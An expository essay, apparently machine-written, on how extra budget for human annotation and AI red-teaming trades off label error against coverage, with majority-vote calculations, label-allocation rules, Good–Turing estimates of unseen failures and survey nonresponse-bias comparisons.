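# Extra effort on hard cases in human annotation and red-teaming: error, coverage and incentives

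## What makes a case hard to reach, and what effort can change

In human annotation, people attach judgements, called labels, to data. They might mark a chatbot's reply "harmful" or "harmless", or mark the better of two replies. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail, in order to find and record its failures. Both cost money, and no budget covers every case. For example, a team that runs a chatbot for questions about medicines might be able to afford either 1,000 more labels or 100 more hours of red-teaming. It has to decide which to buy and which cases to spend it on. Ordinary conversations are plentiful and cheap to label, but the ones that worry the team are hard to judge, almost never occur, or need a pharmacist who is reluctant to do the work.

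*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides annotation into labelling in the narrow sense (saying what an item is), evaluation (scoring an item or choosing between two) and production (writing new data, such as captions). It treats all three as measurement, in which someone defines a concept, turns the definition into instructions, and asks people to apply them item by item. Developers use people's choices between two replies to train a model towards the kind of reply they preferred. To evaluate a model, developers score its answers against reference labels, which are the labels that count as correct. Safety decisions also depend on labels. The medicines team cannot say how many harmful replies its filter lets through until somebody has marked which replies are harmful.

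The US standards agency NIST defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The testing produces a record of prompts, replies and notes on what went wrong, which developers can turn into training examples, tests for the next version, or a reason to delay a release. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 manual and automated examples of red-teaming and found that time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and testers from lay participants to licensed professionals. A hundred hours of red-teaming could therefore mean 200 members of the public for half an hour each, or one specialist for two and a half working weeks, and the two would probably find different things.

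### Difficult items, rare failures, unwilling people

"Hard to reach" has three meanings here, and money acts on each of them differently.

An item can be difficult or ambiguous even when it takes no effort to find. For example, a user writes that they have doubled their dose because the last one did nothing, and the chatbot replies that many people find a higher dose helps. The annotator has trouble deciding whether the reply is harmful, because that depends on the drug, which the user has not named.

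A failure can be rare. Suppose the chatbot refuses questions about dangerous doses in English but answers them when the user switches language late in a long conversation. Anyone who saw the answer would recognise the failure at once, but hardly anyone sees it. If one conversation in 10,000 goes this way, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no example about nine times in ten.

A person can also be unwilling. The pharmacist may turn the work down, or may accept it and click through the items without reading them. *Defining hard-to-survey populations* (2014) separates people who are hard to sample, identify, find or contact, persuade, and interview. Hospital specialists, for example, are easy to find but hard to persuade, while speakers of a small language may be hard to find but glad to help once contacted. Carelessness after a person has agreed is a separate problem. *Temporal Simultaneity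 Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), a study of labels for Setswana political text, calls one such pattern "autopilot labelling" and distinguishes it from the disagreement over "negative" and "neutral" that indirect political language can produce even among careful readers.

A case can be hard in all three ways, but it doesn't have to be. Many ambiguous items are common, and a rare failure may be obvious to the first person who sees it. So collecting five opinions on every conversation in a log won't help a team find a failure that the log doesn't contain, and doubling the time spent searching won't make doubtful replies easier to judge.

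### Error and coverage

Extra effort can reduce measurement error, the difference between the recorded label and the true value. It can also raise coverage, the share of relevant items, people or failure types that the work has reached. Survey statisticians routinely separate the two. Writing on hard-to-reach and hidden populations, the survey organisation NORC lists non-coverage (people had no chance of selection), nonresponse (people were selected but did not answer) and misreporting (people answered wrongly) as separate components of total survey error.

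The medicines team faces the same trade-off between coverage and error when it allocates its 1,000 labels. It could collect one label for each of 1,000 conversations that nobody has read, which would increase coverage, but each label would depend on one person's judgement. Or it could collect five more labels for each of 200 conversations that the first annotator was unsure about, which may reduce error on those 200 but would not cover any new conversations.

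Adding hard cases to a dataset can improve its coverage while raising its error rate. Suppose a log contains 900 easy conversations and 100 hard ones, and annotators mislabel 3% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. A dataset of only the easy conversations covers 90% of the log and contains 27 wrong labels, an error rate of 3%. Adding the hard conversations raises coverage to 100% and the number of wrong labels to 57, so the error rate almost doubles, to 5.7%. The higher error rate alone doesn't show that the larger dataset is worse for the team. A filter trained without the hard conversations has no direct examples of them to learn from, but if label noise (wrong labels in a dataset) is concentrated in those conversations, a filter trained on them may learn the annotators' mistake.

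Coverage is harder to quantify in red-teaming. The team can count the conversations in its log, but nobody has a list of all the ways the chatbot can fail, so nobody can say what share of them 100 hours of testing will find. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that make the system fail, doesn't help much, because a tester can raise it by repeating one working trick with fifty small changes and may still have found only one failure. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes the related point that the goal is a broad awareness of possible failures before deployment, and that collecting clever "gotcha" flags is a poor substitute. Feffer and colleagues argue that the people who write the instructions largely decide the coverage in advance, because the instructions limit which harms an exercise can surface. If they are right, another 100 hours under the same instructions could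 mostly repeat earlier testing.

Red-teaming is also subject to measurement error, because someone has to judge whether a given reply was a failure, and that judgement can be wrong like any other label.

### Questions with an answer and questions without one

Measurement error presupposes a true value, and not every labelling question has one. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, contrasts "Does this image contain a bird?", where people mostly agree and a single correct label makes sense, with "Is this comment toxic?", where informed people doing their best may still differ. She calls such differences human label variation, preferring "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter implies that the views cannot all hold. She distinguishes such differences from plain errors, such as slips of attention.

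Collecting more labels averages out random errors but not systematic ones. For example, annotators may be asked whether a dose in the chatbot's reply exceeds the maximum on the package leaflet. A tired annotator will now and then get this wrong, and a majority vote over several labels will remove many such mistakes, as long as annotators are right more often than wrong and do not all make mistakes on the same items. But if everyone misreads the leaflet's daily maximum as the maximum per dose, fifty labels will agree on the wrong answer. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes random disagreement, which comes from passing inattention or fatigue, from systematic disagreement, which comes from causes such as an ambiguous codebook or an annotator's stable bias. Harvey and colleagues object to treating agreement between annotators as proof of quality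 for the same reason, since agreement is a sign that a measurement is repeatable, and a repeatable measurement can still be wrong.

If the question is whether the reply sounds condescending, additional labels will give a steadier estimate of how opinion divides, but there may be no correct answer for them to converge on. That estimate is useful to a team that wants to know how many of its users will take offence, provided the team keeps the individual labels, which developers often don't. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that major public datasets of human preferences hold either one annotator's label per item or a single consensus label, so nobody can recover from them how opinion divided.

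Telling the two situations apart itself takes judgement, as an item in *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) shows. Four annotators had to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The first sentence said that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second read "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." One annotator chose "follows", one chose "contradicts", and two chose "neither" because the first sentence gives only the low end of the price. Each wrote a one-sentence explanation. At least a month later, all four judged the explanations without seeing who had written which. The annotator who had chosen "contradicts" rejected their own explanation, while two of the other three accepted it. *VariErr NLI* counts a label as an error when nobody who gave it still stands by their explanation,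 so "contradicts" was an error here. It would have counted as legitimate variation if the test had been whether most of the other annotators accepted the explanation.

The practical consequence is that a team should find out why two annotators differ before it buys a third label. Harvey and colleagues list five sources of trouble:

- error, where the annotator did not follow the instructions
- ambiguity, where the instructions do not settle the case
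- impossibility, where the data do not contain enough to settle it
- subjectivity, where the answer depends on the annotator's values or beliefs
- identity, where the wrong sort of annotator did the work, for example an AI system standing in for people whose preferences the team wanted to know

Retraining or feedback may help with error, but not with the conversation that never names the drug, which is a case of impossibility. The team has to recover the missing context or drop that item. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) also treats missing context and differing perspectives as separate problems, with deliberation between annotators as one response to differing perspectives. The advice on subjective items conflicts. Harvey and colleagues suggest clearer instructions or refined categories, which in effect impose an answer, whereas Plank wants every annotator's label kept and published. A team that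 needs a rule for its filter will lean towards imposing an answer, while one that wants to learn what its users think has more reason to side with Plank.

### Annotators as survey respondents

Survey researchers have studied how people answer questions, and who declines to, for far longer than AI developers have bought labels. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that much of what survey researchers learned should carry over to labelling because it closely resembles a web survey, in which a person reads a prompt and picks from a closed set of answers. The standard model of how people answer has four steps. In comprehension, the person works out what the question and options mean. In retrieval, they search memory for relevant information. In integration, they use that information to form an answer, and in mapping, they fit the answer to one of the options. People can also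 return to an earlier step, for instance when the options change their reading of the question.

An annotator who judges the chatbot's advice on doubled doses can go wrong at any of these points. They may take "harmful" to mean "rude". They may not know or remember that the drug is dangerous in excess, or may know it and fail to connect it with this user's message. Or they may reach a sensible view ("harmful for some drugs") and find only "yes" and "no" to choose from. Extra effort has to address the step where the error occurs. Clearer instructions help with comprehension, an expert has more knowledge to retrieve, and a "don't know" option lets annotators report real doubt.

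All four steps take effort, and people often try to save it. Satisficing means giving an acceptable answer with little thought instead of looking for the best one. A respondent may settle for the first option that seems reasonable, say "yes" to every yes/no question (acquiescence), or choose the same position in every row of a grid (straightlining). In motivated misreporting, respondents learn that a "yes" brings follow-up questions and start to answer "no". The same could happen in labelling, where an annotator who must justify every "harmful" label in writing has a reason to find fewer harmful replies. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, regards satisficing as a supplement to the four-step model because it adds the motivational sources of error that a purely cognitive account leaves out. The temptation to save effort is presumably greatest on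 hard items, which need the most thought. This explains the interest in pay and in golden questions, which are items with a known answer that a manager hides among the others to check an annotator's work.

Labelling also resembles surveys in that who chooses to take part can bias the results. Eckman and colleagues imagine a survey on health insurance that hands out invitations in doctors' waiting rooms. It would overstate insurance coverage, because insured people are more likely to be there. Survey researchers speak of nonresponse bias when the people who answer differ in this way from those who do not. In labelling, a keen cyclist annoyed by cars in bike lanes is more likely than others to sign up to label photographs of possible violations, and more likely to see a violation in them. Recruiting people who are less eager to take part might correct the balance. Survey researchers have also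 been able to check whether people who needed persuading answer with the same care.

The analogy between surveys and labelling has limits, several of which Eckman and colleagues set out. A labelling job repeats much the same question over similar items and often ends when the worker decides to stop, whereas a survey asks many different questions and ends when they run out. Practice, boredom and contrast with the previous item can therefore affect labels more than survey answers, and one annotator may supply far more labels than another. Surveys mostly ask people about themselves, while annotators mostly judge something outside themselves, so a second person or an expert can check a label but not, for example, a respondent's report of their own mood. A survey estimates a figure for a population, while labels usually serve to train a model that will predict labels for unseen items. Preference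 labels come closest to survey answers, because "which reply is more helpful?" is an opinion question.

Red-teaming fits the model less well, because a tester has to invent an attack rather than map an answer onto a list of options. A tester who keeps reusing whatever worked last time is plausibly satisficing, but this extends the theory and would need its own evidence.

### The kinds of evidence

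Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how quickly a majority vote improves when annotators err independently, but not whether those assumptions hold. Surveys checked against official records come closer to real behaviour. Researchers can compare the answers of reluctant respondents (people who answered only after repeated contact or persuasion, or who had a low estimated chance of answering) with those records, and so measure separately how much bias persuasion removed and how much error it added. However, those respondents were describing their own lives, so the findings apply to annotators only to the extent that the two tasks are similar.

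Controlled experiments vary the budget, the pay or the checking and hold the rest steady, so they give the best grounds for attributing a difference to effort or incentives. However, they tend to involve short tasks that nobody's job depends on. Observed red-teaming exercises and bounties (standing offers of payment for each failure that outsiders report) take place under real conditions, but there is seldom a comparison group, and the organisers do not know how many failures remained. In audits of difficult benchmarks, specialists re-examine reference labels that were expensive to produce and can estimate how much error remains, though they can make mistakes too. Interviews with annotators and red-teamers can show why someone took a shortcut or avoided a kind of work, which a dataset rarely records, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens.

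## Mathematical models of one more label and one more test

Suppose that each of the medicines team's annotators has probability p of correctly judging whether a dose exceeds the leaflet's maximum, and that their errors are independent. Simple counting then gives the accuracy of a majority vote.

### Majority votes among independent annotators

With three annotators, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are. Any of the three could be the one who is wrong, and each of those cases has probability p²(1 − p), so the total is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). With five annotators, there are five ways for one to be wrong and ten ways for two, so the total is p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)². *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) gives the formula for any odd number of annotators, which adds the probabilities of all outcomes in which fewer than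 half are wrong.

| Accuracy of one annotator | 1 label | 3 labels | 5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.896 | 0.942 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.593 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.352 | 0.317 |

A majority vote removes a larger share of errors when annotators are more accurate, and almost none when they are barely better than chance. Going from one label to three changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is zero at p = 0.5 and negative below it. The gain peaks near p = 0.79 and shrinks above that only because very accurate annotators leave so little error to remove. Three labels remove 85% of the errors at p = 0.95, about half at 0.80 and 6% at 0.55. At 0.55, the team would need roughly 70 labels per item to match one label from an annotator who is right 80% of the time.

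This is a problem for hard cases, because p is likely to be close to 0.5 on them. It can also fall below 0.5 if an item is misleading, for example if the leaflet sets a lower maximum for older patients in a footnote that most annotators miss. Extra votes then make the wrong answer more likely to win, and the team would do better to change the instructions or ask a pharmacist.

A second label doesn't make a vote more accurate. If the two annotators agree, the first answer stands, and if they disagree, a coin toss decides. Accuracy is therefore p² + p(1 − p), which equals p, the accuracy of a single annotator. But the second label shows which conversations need a third. At p = 0.8, two annotators disagree on 32% of conversations. If the team buys a third label only for those, it gets the same 0.896 accuracy as labeling every conversation three times, with an average of 2.32 labels per conversation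 instead of 3. A budget of 1,000 labels then covers about 430 conversations instead of 333.

### Shared mistakes and mixed difficulty

Shared mistakes limit how accurate a majority vote can be. Suppose everyone misreads the leaflet in the same way on 10% of the conversations. If each annotator is right 80% of the time overall, they must be right 89% of the time on the other conversations. Three labels then give an accuracy of 0.869, compared with 0.896 if all errors were independent. Five give 0.890 instead of 0.942, and adding more labels can't raise the accuracy above 0.90.

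Differences in difficulty can reduce the benefit of extra labels even more, even if no annotator copies another. Take 100 hard conversations on which annotators are right 70% of the time on average. If all 100 were equally hard, five labels each would raise accuracy to 0.84. But suppose annotators are right 90% of the time on 60 of them and 40% of the time on the other 40, which still averages 70%. Three labels each then give an accuracy of 0.724, and five give 0.722. As more labels are added, accuracy falls towards 0.60, because the majority vote becomes right on the 60 easier conversations and wrong on the other 40. A team that knew only the average would expect five labels to gain 14 percentage points and would get two. Sheng and colleagues list correlated errors and differences in difficulty among the things their analysis leaves out.

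When annotators differ in skill, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best annotator alone. If three annotators are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time. The team would do slightly better to use only the best annotator's labels, provided it knows who that is. If the three were closer together, at 65%, 70% and 75%, the majority would be right 78.5% of the time, more often than the best annotator.

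### Where to put the next label

The team has usually seen some labels before it decides where to spend the rest of its money. Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014), in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, illustrate the choice with three yes/no items and a remaining budget of one label. Item 1 has two "yes" labels, item 2 has one "yes" and one "no", and item 3 has a single "yes".

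Chen and colleagues first try to solve this without assuming anything about how hard the items are. For each item, let θ be the share of the whole crowd of annotators who would answer "yes". They assume that the crowd's majority is right, so the true answer is "yes" whenever θ is at least 0.5. A third label on item 1 cannot change the majority, so it gains nothing. Item 2 is tied, and a coin toss would be right half the time. A third label would break the tie correctly with probability θ or 1 − θ, whichever is larger, so if θ is 0.6 the gain is 0.1. On item 3, a second label of "no" would tie with the first "yes", which helps if that "yes" was wrong and hurts if it was right. Another label on item 3 therefore has an expected gain of 0.4 if θ is 0.2, but an expected loss of 0.1 if θ is 0.8. θ is unknown for both items, and no single choice is best for all possible values of θ.

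A prior resolves this. It is an assumption about which values of θ are plausible before any labels arrive. Chen and colleagues use the simplest one, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After two "yes" labels, for example, the chance that the next label is also "yes" is 3/4, and the chance that the true answer is "yes" is 7/8. Repeating this calculation for each item shows how much one more label would change confidence in its leading answer.

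| Item | Labels so far | Confidence now | If next is "yes" | If next is "no" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, yes | 7/8 | 15/16 | 11/16 | 3/4 × 1/16 − 1/4 × 3/16 = 0 |
| 2 | yes, no | 1/2 | 11/16 | 11/16 | 3/16 |
| 3 | yes | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1/2 | 2/3 × 1/8 − 1/3 × 1/4 = 0 |

The label should go to item 2. Its value for each of the other two items is zero because one label cannot overturn the leading answer on either, and so cannot change the decision.

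This calculation is a poor guide when more than one label is left to buy. Once every tie is broken, each item scores zero, even though two or three more labels together could reverse an answer. Chen and colleagues prove that a rule that always picks the item with the highest expected gain, and breaks equal scores by picking the first item on the list, eventually buys labels only for that first item. The best sequence can be computed in principle, but the number of situations to consider grows exponentially with the budget.

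Their alternative, the "optimistic knowledge gradient", scores each item by the better of its two possible outcomes. Items 1, 2 and 3 then score 1/16, 3/16 and 1/8. The team buys a label for item 2, updates the figures and scores everything again. Item 2 now scores 1/8, the same as item 3, so the next label could go to either. Scores are always above zero and shrink as labels accumulate, so every item eventually gets another label. Chen and colleagues prove that accuracy approaches 100% as the budget grows without limit. This result depends on the crowd's majority being right about every item, which would not hold for the 40 misleading conversations above.

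The rule favours hard items less than one might expect. An item with no labels scores 1/4 and an item with one label scores 1/8, while an item on which twenty annotators have split ten to ten scores only 0.08. The rule therefore buys a second label for an item that has one before it buys another label for the contested item. Chen and colleagues endorse this, arguing that the few highly ambiguous items should be put aside when the budget is limited. That is reasonable if every item counts equally, but a safety team may well care more about the contested item than about ten routine ones. The team could multiply the contested item's score by ten, which would put it first.

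A cruder rule sends new labels to whichever items have the most mixed labels so far. Sheng and colleagues explain why this wastes money when annotators are unreliable. If annotators are right 60% of the time, an item with 600 "yes" and 400 "no" labels looks very mixed, although the answer is practically certain. Three such annotators who all agree will be wrong almost a quarter of the time, but their item never gets another label under this rule. Sheng and colleagues instead estimate the probability that the leading answer is wrong, using much the same calculation as Chen and colleagues. They combine this with uncertainty sampling, which chooses the items for which the current model's predictions are least certain. An item then gets a high score only if both its labels and the model's prediction are uncertain.

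### One label each, or several on fewer items

Chen and colleagues try to label as many items as possible correctly from a fixed list. The team building the filter has the same problem when it makes a set of reference labels for testing. When it trains the filter, it wants good decisions on conversations that nobody has labelled, and it can tolerate some wrong labels if there are enough right ones to learn from. This makes it more attractive to label more conversations with fewer labels each.

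Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, work out when to collect only one label per item. Their method trains a model on the raw labels and then compares each annotator's labels with the model's predictions. An annotator who often disagrees with the model is probably careless, so the method gives that person's labels less weight when it trains the model again. It can therefore estimate annotators' reliability from one label per item, as long as each annotator labels enough items.

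They derive an upper bound on the model's extra error, meaning its error beyond that of the best model of its type. For a fixed total number of labels, with r labels per item, the bound is proportional to

√r / (1 − 2β)

where β is the average probability that the method still gives to the wrong answer after it has seen the r labels. More labels per item reduce β, but they also raise √r, because the same budget then covers fewer items. Suppose annotators are right 90% of the time. The expression comes to 1.56 with one label per item and 1.93 with three, so one label is better. At 70% accuracy it comes to 6.25 with one label and 4.67 with three, so three are better. According to Khetan and colleagues, one label per item is the best choice once annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time.

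This threshold assumes that there are two equally common answers, that all annotators are equally accurate on all items, that the budget is large, and that unlabelled items are free. It also comes from comparing upper bounds on error, and the option with the lower bound may not have the lower actual error. Khetan and colleagues report that single labels also did well at lower accuracies in their experiments.

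Equal difficulty is the condition the medicines team is least likely to meet. Its annotators may be right on 97% of easy conversations and 70% of hard ones, and the threshold lies between those two rates. A natural extension would be to label easy conversations once and hard ones several times, but the theorem does not cover that case.

The assumption that items are free also matters a great deal. Sheng and colleagues count the cost of obtaining an item separately from the cost of labelling it. Suppose an item costs three units and each label costs one. Then 800 units buy 200 items with one label each or 100 items with five. If items cost nothing, the same money buys 800 items with one label each or only 160 with five. Rare failures are expensive to find, which is a reason to label each one repeatedly. If a kind of harmful reply appears once in 10,000 conversations, five more labels on one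 example cost very little compared with finding another.

Sheng and colleagues also consider how much the model has already learned. Early in training, each new example tends to improve the model a lot, so the team should buy more. Later the gains shrink, and if labels are unreliable, relabelling existing examples may help more. In one of their simulations with free items, relabelling did better than buying new examples when annotators were right 60% of the time and the team already had 100 examples, but worse when annotators were right 80% of the time and the team had 50.

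### The search for rare failures

Labelling models assume that the team already has the item. A red-teamer has to find it first. Suppose the chatbot can fail in several distinct ways, and any one test triggers failure type i with probability pᵢ. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of types found is therefore the sum, over all types, of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

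In an invented example, there are ten types of failure. Five of them each turn up once in 100 tests on average, and the other five each turn up once in 10,000.

| Tests | Common types found | Rare types found | Total | Chance that the next test finds a new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.75 | 0.15 | 4.9 | 1 in 340 |
| 3,000 | 5.00 | 1.30 | 6.3 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 30,000 | 5.00 | 4.75 | 9.8 | 1 in 40,000 |

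The team finds about 4.9 types in the first 300 tests, or one for every 61 tests. It finds about 1.4 more in the next 2,700, which works out to over 1,900 tests for each new type. Between the 500th and the 1,000th test, the team can expect only 0.26 new types, so it might easily conclude that the chatbot had five ways of failing and that it had found them all.

Whether 3,000 tests are enough depends on what the team means by coverage. It has found 63% of the failure types, but those types account for more than 99% of the failures that such tests produce. If all failures were equally bad, the team would have little reason to keep testing. But if a rare type of failure gives a user a fatal dose, its low frequency in testing is not a good reason to ignore it, particularly if some users will look for it.

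### Estimating what is still unseen

In a real exercise nobody knows the probabilities, so the team cannot draw up this table, but it can estimate the chance that the next test will reveal something new. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species in a forest they have yet to see. It applies the method to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many automatically generated inputs. Each distinct behaviour of the software counts as a "species". The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input reveals a new species is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs.

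A team can use the tests it has already run to estimate the chance that the next one will reveal a new type of failure. Suppose it has run 300 tests and sets one aside at random. The failure in that test is new, compared with the other 299, exactly when its type occurs nowhere else. So the share of tests whose failure type occurs only once is the chance that the test set aside shows a type the other 299 missed. *Forking* (2026) gives the same result as an identity. If pᵢ is the probability that a draw is of type i, the expected number of types seen once in n + 1 draws is the sum of (n + 1)pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Dividing by n + 1 leaves the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, which is the probability that the next draw after the first n is of a new type.

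Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image-processing program. After twelve hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 execution paths (routes through the program's code) had occurred exactly once, so the estimate was 447 divided by 63.6 million, or 7 in a million. After a day it had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. Böhme contrasts this with the obvious measure, the time since the last discovery, which varied by up to four orders of magnitude. The last new path was 18 minutes old at twelve hours and 31 seconds old at 24 hours, even though discoveries had become much rarer.

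Estimating the total number of species is harder. Böhme uses a method that takes the number of paths already found and adds a figure based on how many occurred once and how many occurred twice. After twelve hours, his figures imply about 6,370 paths in all. After a week of fuzzing, the estimate was 5,408, of which the fuzzer had found 5,392. The first estimate therefore made the search seem less complete than it was.

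Red-teamers also have far fewer tests. In the invented example, 300 tests will produce an average of about 0.9 types seen exactly once, which gives the right answer of about 0.3%. But any single exercise will produce a whole number of such types, such as 0, 1 or 2, giving an estimate of 0%, 0.33% or 0.67%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for the Good–Turing estimate that holds whatever the probabilities are. With 95% confidence, the true value is within about 30 percentage points of the estimate for 300 independent tests, and within about 9 for 3,000. The typical error is much smaller, but the guarantee is too loose to distinguish a risk of 0.3% from one of 0.03%.

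The answer also depends on what counts as a new type. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied the estimate to units of text grouped by shared words. When the groups were very narrow, nearly every unit was its own group, and the estimated chance of something new stayed close to 100%. A red team that counts each wording of a trick as a separate failure will also keep getting a high estimate, while one that uses a single broad category such as "bad medical advice" will soon seem to have found everything.

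If the tests find no failures, then no failure type has occurred once and the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic after 300 tests. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that would still give a clean run a 5% chance. If each test fails with probability q, then n tests all pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives approximately 3/n, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After 300 clean tests, the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. It would need 3,000 clean tests to get below 0.1%, and 30,000 to get below 1 in 10,000.

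Software testers who have seen no failures can also estimate the risk of one by counting all the behaviours they have seen. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no error has appeared, the chance of seeing any new behaviour is an upper bound on the chance of seeing an error, because any error must be among the behaviours not yet seen. This works less well for a chatbot, which may answer the same question safely nine times and dangerously the tenth. A kind of conversation that testers have seen many times can still lead to a failure.

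The 3/n bound also assumes that the team fixed the number of tests beforehand. If the team checks the bound after every batch and stops when it likes the answer, its 95% confidence level no longer holds. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper bound on the probability of an unseen failure that remains valid no matter when the tester stops. In trials where the true probability was known, this bound maintained its stated 95% reliability throughout. Two bounds based on Good–Turing were never wrong, which suggests that they were looser than necessary.

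### Testers who learn and copy

All these calculations assume that each failure type has the same probability in every test and that tests do not influence one another. Human testing doesn't meet these assumptions, because a red-teamer who gets a slightly odd reply to a role-play prompt will try more role-play, and a good one will change approach several times in an afternoon.

Suppose a failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing under ordinary questioning, but a 1 in 20 chance when the tester poses as a nurse. After 300 ordinary questions without a failure, the 3/n bound puts the failure rate below 1%. That is correct for ordinary questions, but the bound doesn't apply to a 301st test in which the tester first poses as a nurse.

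Fuzzers that learn from their own results, known as greybox fuzzers, have the same problem. In his 2018 experiments, Böhme found that the estimates were reasonably accurate for one such fuzzer and improved as testing continued. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) report in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for fixed sampling substantially understate the remaining risk, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer learns. An engineer who relied on these estimators might stop testing when the risk appeared acceptable, even though reaching that level could take orders of magnitude longer. Böhme and his colleagues propose corrected estimators, but these are for software, and a human tester's next attempt is presumably harder to model than a fuzzer's next input.

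Copying reduces the number of independent tests. If ten testers run 30 tests each and nine of them use the first one's prompts, the team has 300 results but only about 30 independent ones. The bound after a clean run should then be about 10% rather than 1%. Copying also lowers the Good–Turing estimate. If 300 tests turn up four failure types, once each, the estimate is 1.3%. If colleagues then reproduce each of the four, no type has occurred exactly once and the estimate drops to zero, even though nobody has tested anything new. Instructions to avoid repeats raise the estimate instead. If 300 tests turn up twenty failures that all differ because testers were trying to be original, the estimate is 6.7%, however few types remain undiscovered.

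The estimate can also go wrong when one test reveals several new types. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program whose 100th test is the first to enter a long branch of code. The number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good–Turing estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which cannot be a probability. They instead count the tests that contain at least one such element. There are three, so the estimate becomes 0.03. A long red-teaming conversation that exposes six related failures should be treated the same way.

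Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the kind of test that produced it. Böhme stresses that his figures hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. If the medicines team's testers all write in English, they have zero probability of triggering a failure that requires switching languages, and neither 300 nor 30,000 tests will reveal it or provide any evidence that it exists.

Testers can keep learning and sharing tricks, since that is how they find failures that random questions would almost never reach. But a team that also wants a defensible figure could set aside part of its budget for tests drawn at random from real conversations, fix the number of those tests in advance, and apply the 3/n bound only to them.

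## Surveys checked against official records

The majority-vote formula takes p, the chance that one annotator is right, as an input, so the medicines team can't use it to work out whether a pharmacist who agreed after the fifth email has the same p as one who volunteered at once. Surveys give the most direct evidence on this, because survey organisations log how often they called each person, who refused at first, and when each interview took place. For some questions, such as whether someone received unemployment benefit, researchers can also compare the answer with an official record.

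Researchers can rarely check surveys against official records. *Assessing Nonresponse Bias in Macro Indicators*, which uses two Israeli national surveys, describes contact logs as often available but merged administrative records as rarely so. Much of the research on reluctant respondents therefore relies on weaker signs of quality, such as the number of questions people leave blank.

### Two biases that can cancel

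Suppose an employment agency's files cover everyone in a survey's sample, including the people who never answer. Researchers can then work out three rates: the rate in the files for the whole sample, the rate in the files for the people who answered, and the rate that those people reported. Subtracting one from another splits the survey's error into two parts:

total bias = nonresponse bias + measurement bias

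Nonresponse bias is the respondents' rate in the official records minus the whole sample's rate in those records. Measurement bias is the rate respondents reported minus their rate in the records.

In a hypothetical case, 30% of the jobseekers in a sample took a training course last year. Half of the sample answers the first request, and 26% of those people took a course. Some respondents claim a course they never took, which adds 3 percentage points, so the survey's estimate is 29%. The researchers then keep calling until 80% of the sample has answered. Of the late respondents, 34% took a course, which raises the true rate among all respondents to 29%. False claims again add 3 points, so the estimate becomes 32%.

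| | True rate among respondents | Nonresponse bias | Measurement bias | Estimate | Total bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request only | 26% | −4 | +3 | 29% | −1 |
| After follow-up | 29% | −1 | +3 | 32% | +2 |

After the follow-up, the respondents resemble the whole sample much more closely, and the late ones answered just as accurately as the early ones. But the estimate is further from the truth than before, because the follow-up removed most of a bias that had been offsetting another. Someone who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that the late respondents answered carelessly.

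If people forgot courses instead of inventing them, and the measurement bias was −3, both biases would be negative. The same follow-up would then reduce the total bias from −7 to −4. Late respondents make up three-eighths of the final group, so they would have to under-report by 11 points instead of 3 to cancel that gain. Including reluctant people can therefore improve the estimate even if their answers are somewhat worse.

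The decomposition applies to rates and averages, which can be right even when many individual answers are wrong. If ten respondents in a hundred report a course they didn't take and ten others leave out one they did, the measurement bias is zero even though a fifth of the answers are false.

### What more calls add to coverage

The nonresponse bias in a rate equals the share of the sample that did not answer multiplied by the difference between the respondents' rate and the nonrespondents' rate. In the invented case, those who do not answer the first request have a true rate of 34%, so the bias is 0.5 × (26 − 34) = −4 percentage points. After the follow-up, it is 0.2 × (29 − 34) = −1 point.

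A higher response rate reduces this bias only if it brings in people who differ from those already in the survey. If the late respondents had also had a true rate of 26%, the missing share would still have fallen from 50% to 20%, but those still missing would have had a rate of 46%. The bias would have stayed at 0.2 × (26 − 46) = −4, despite the money spent on the extra calls.

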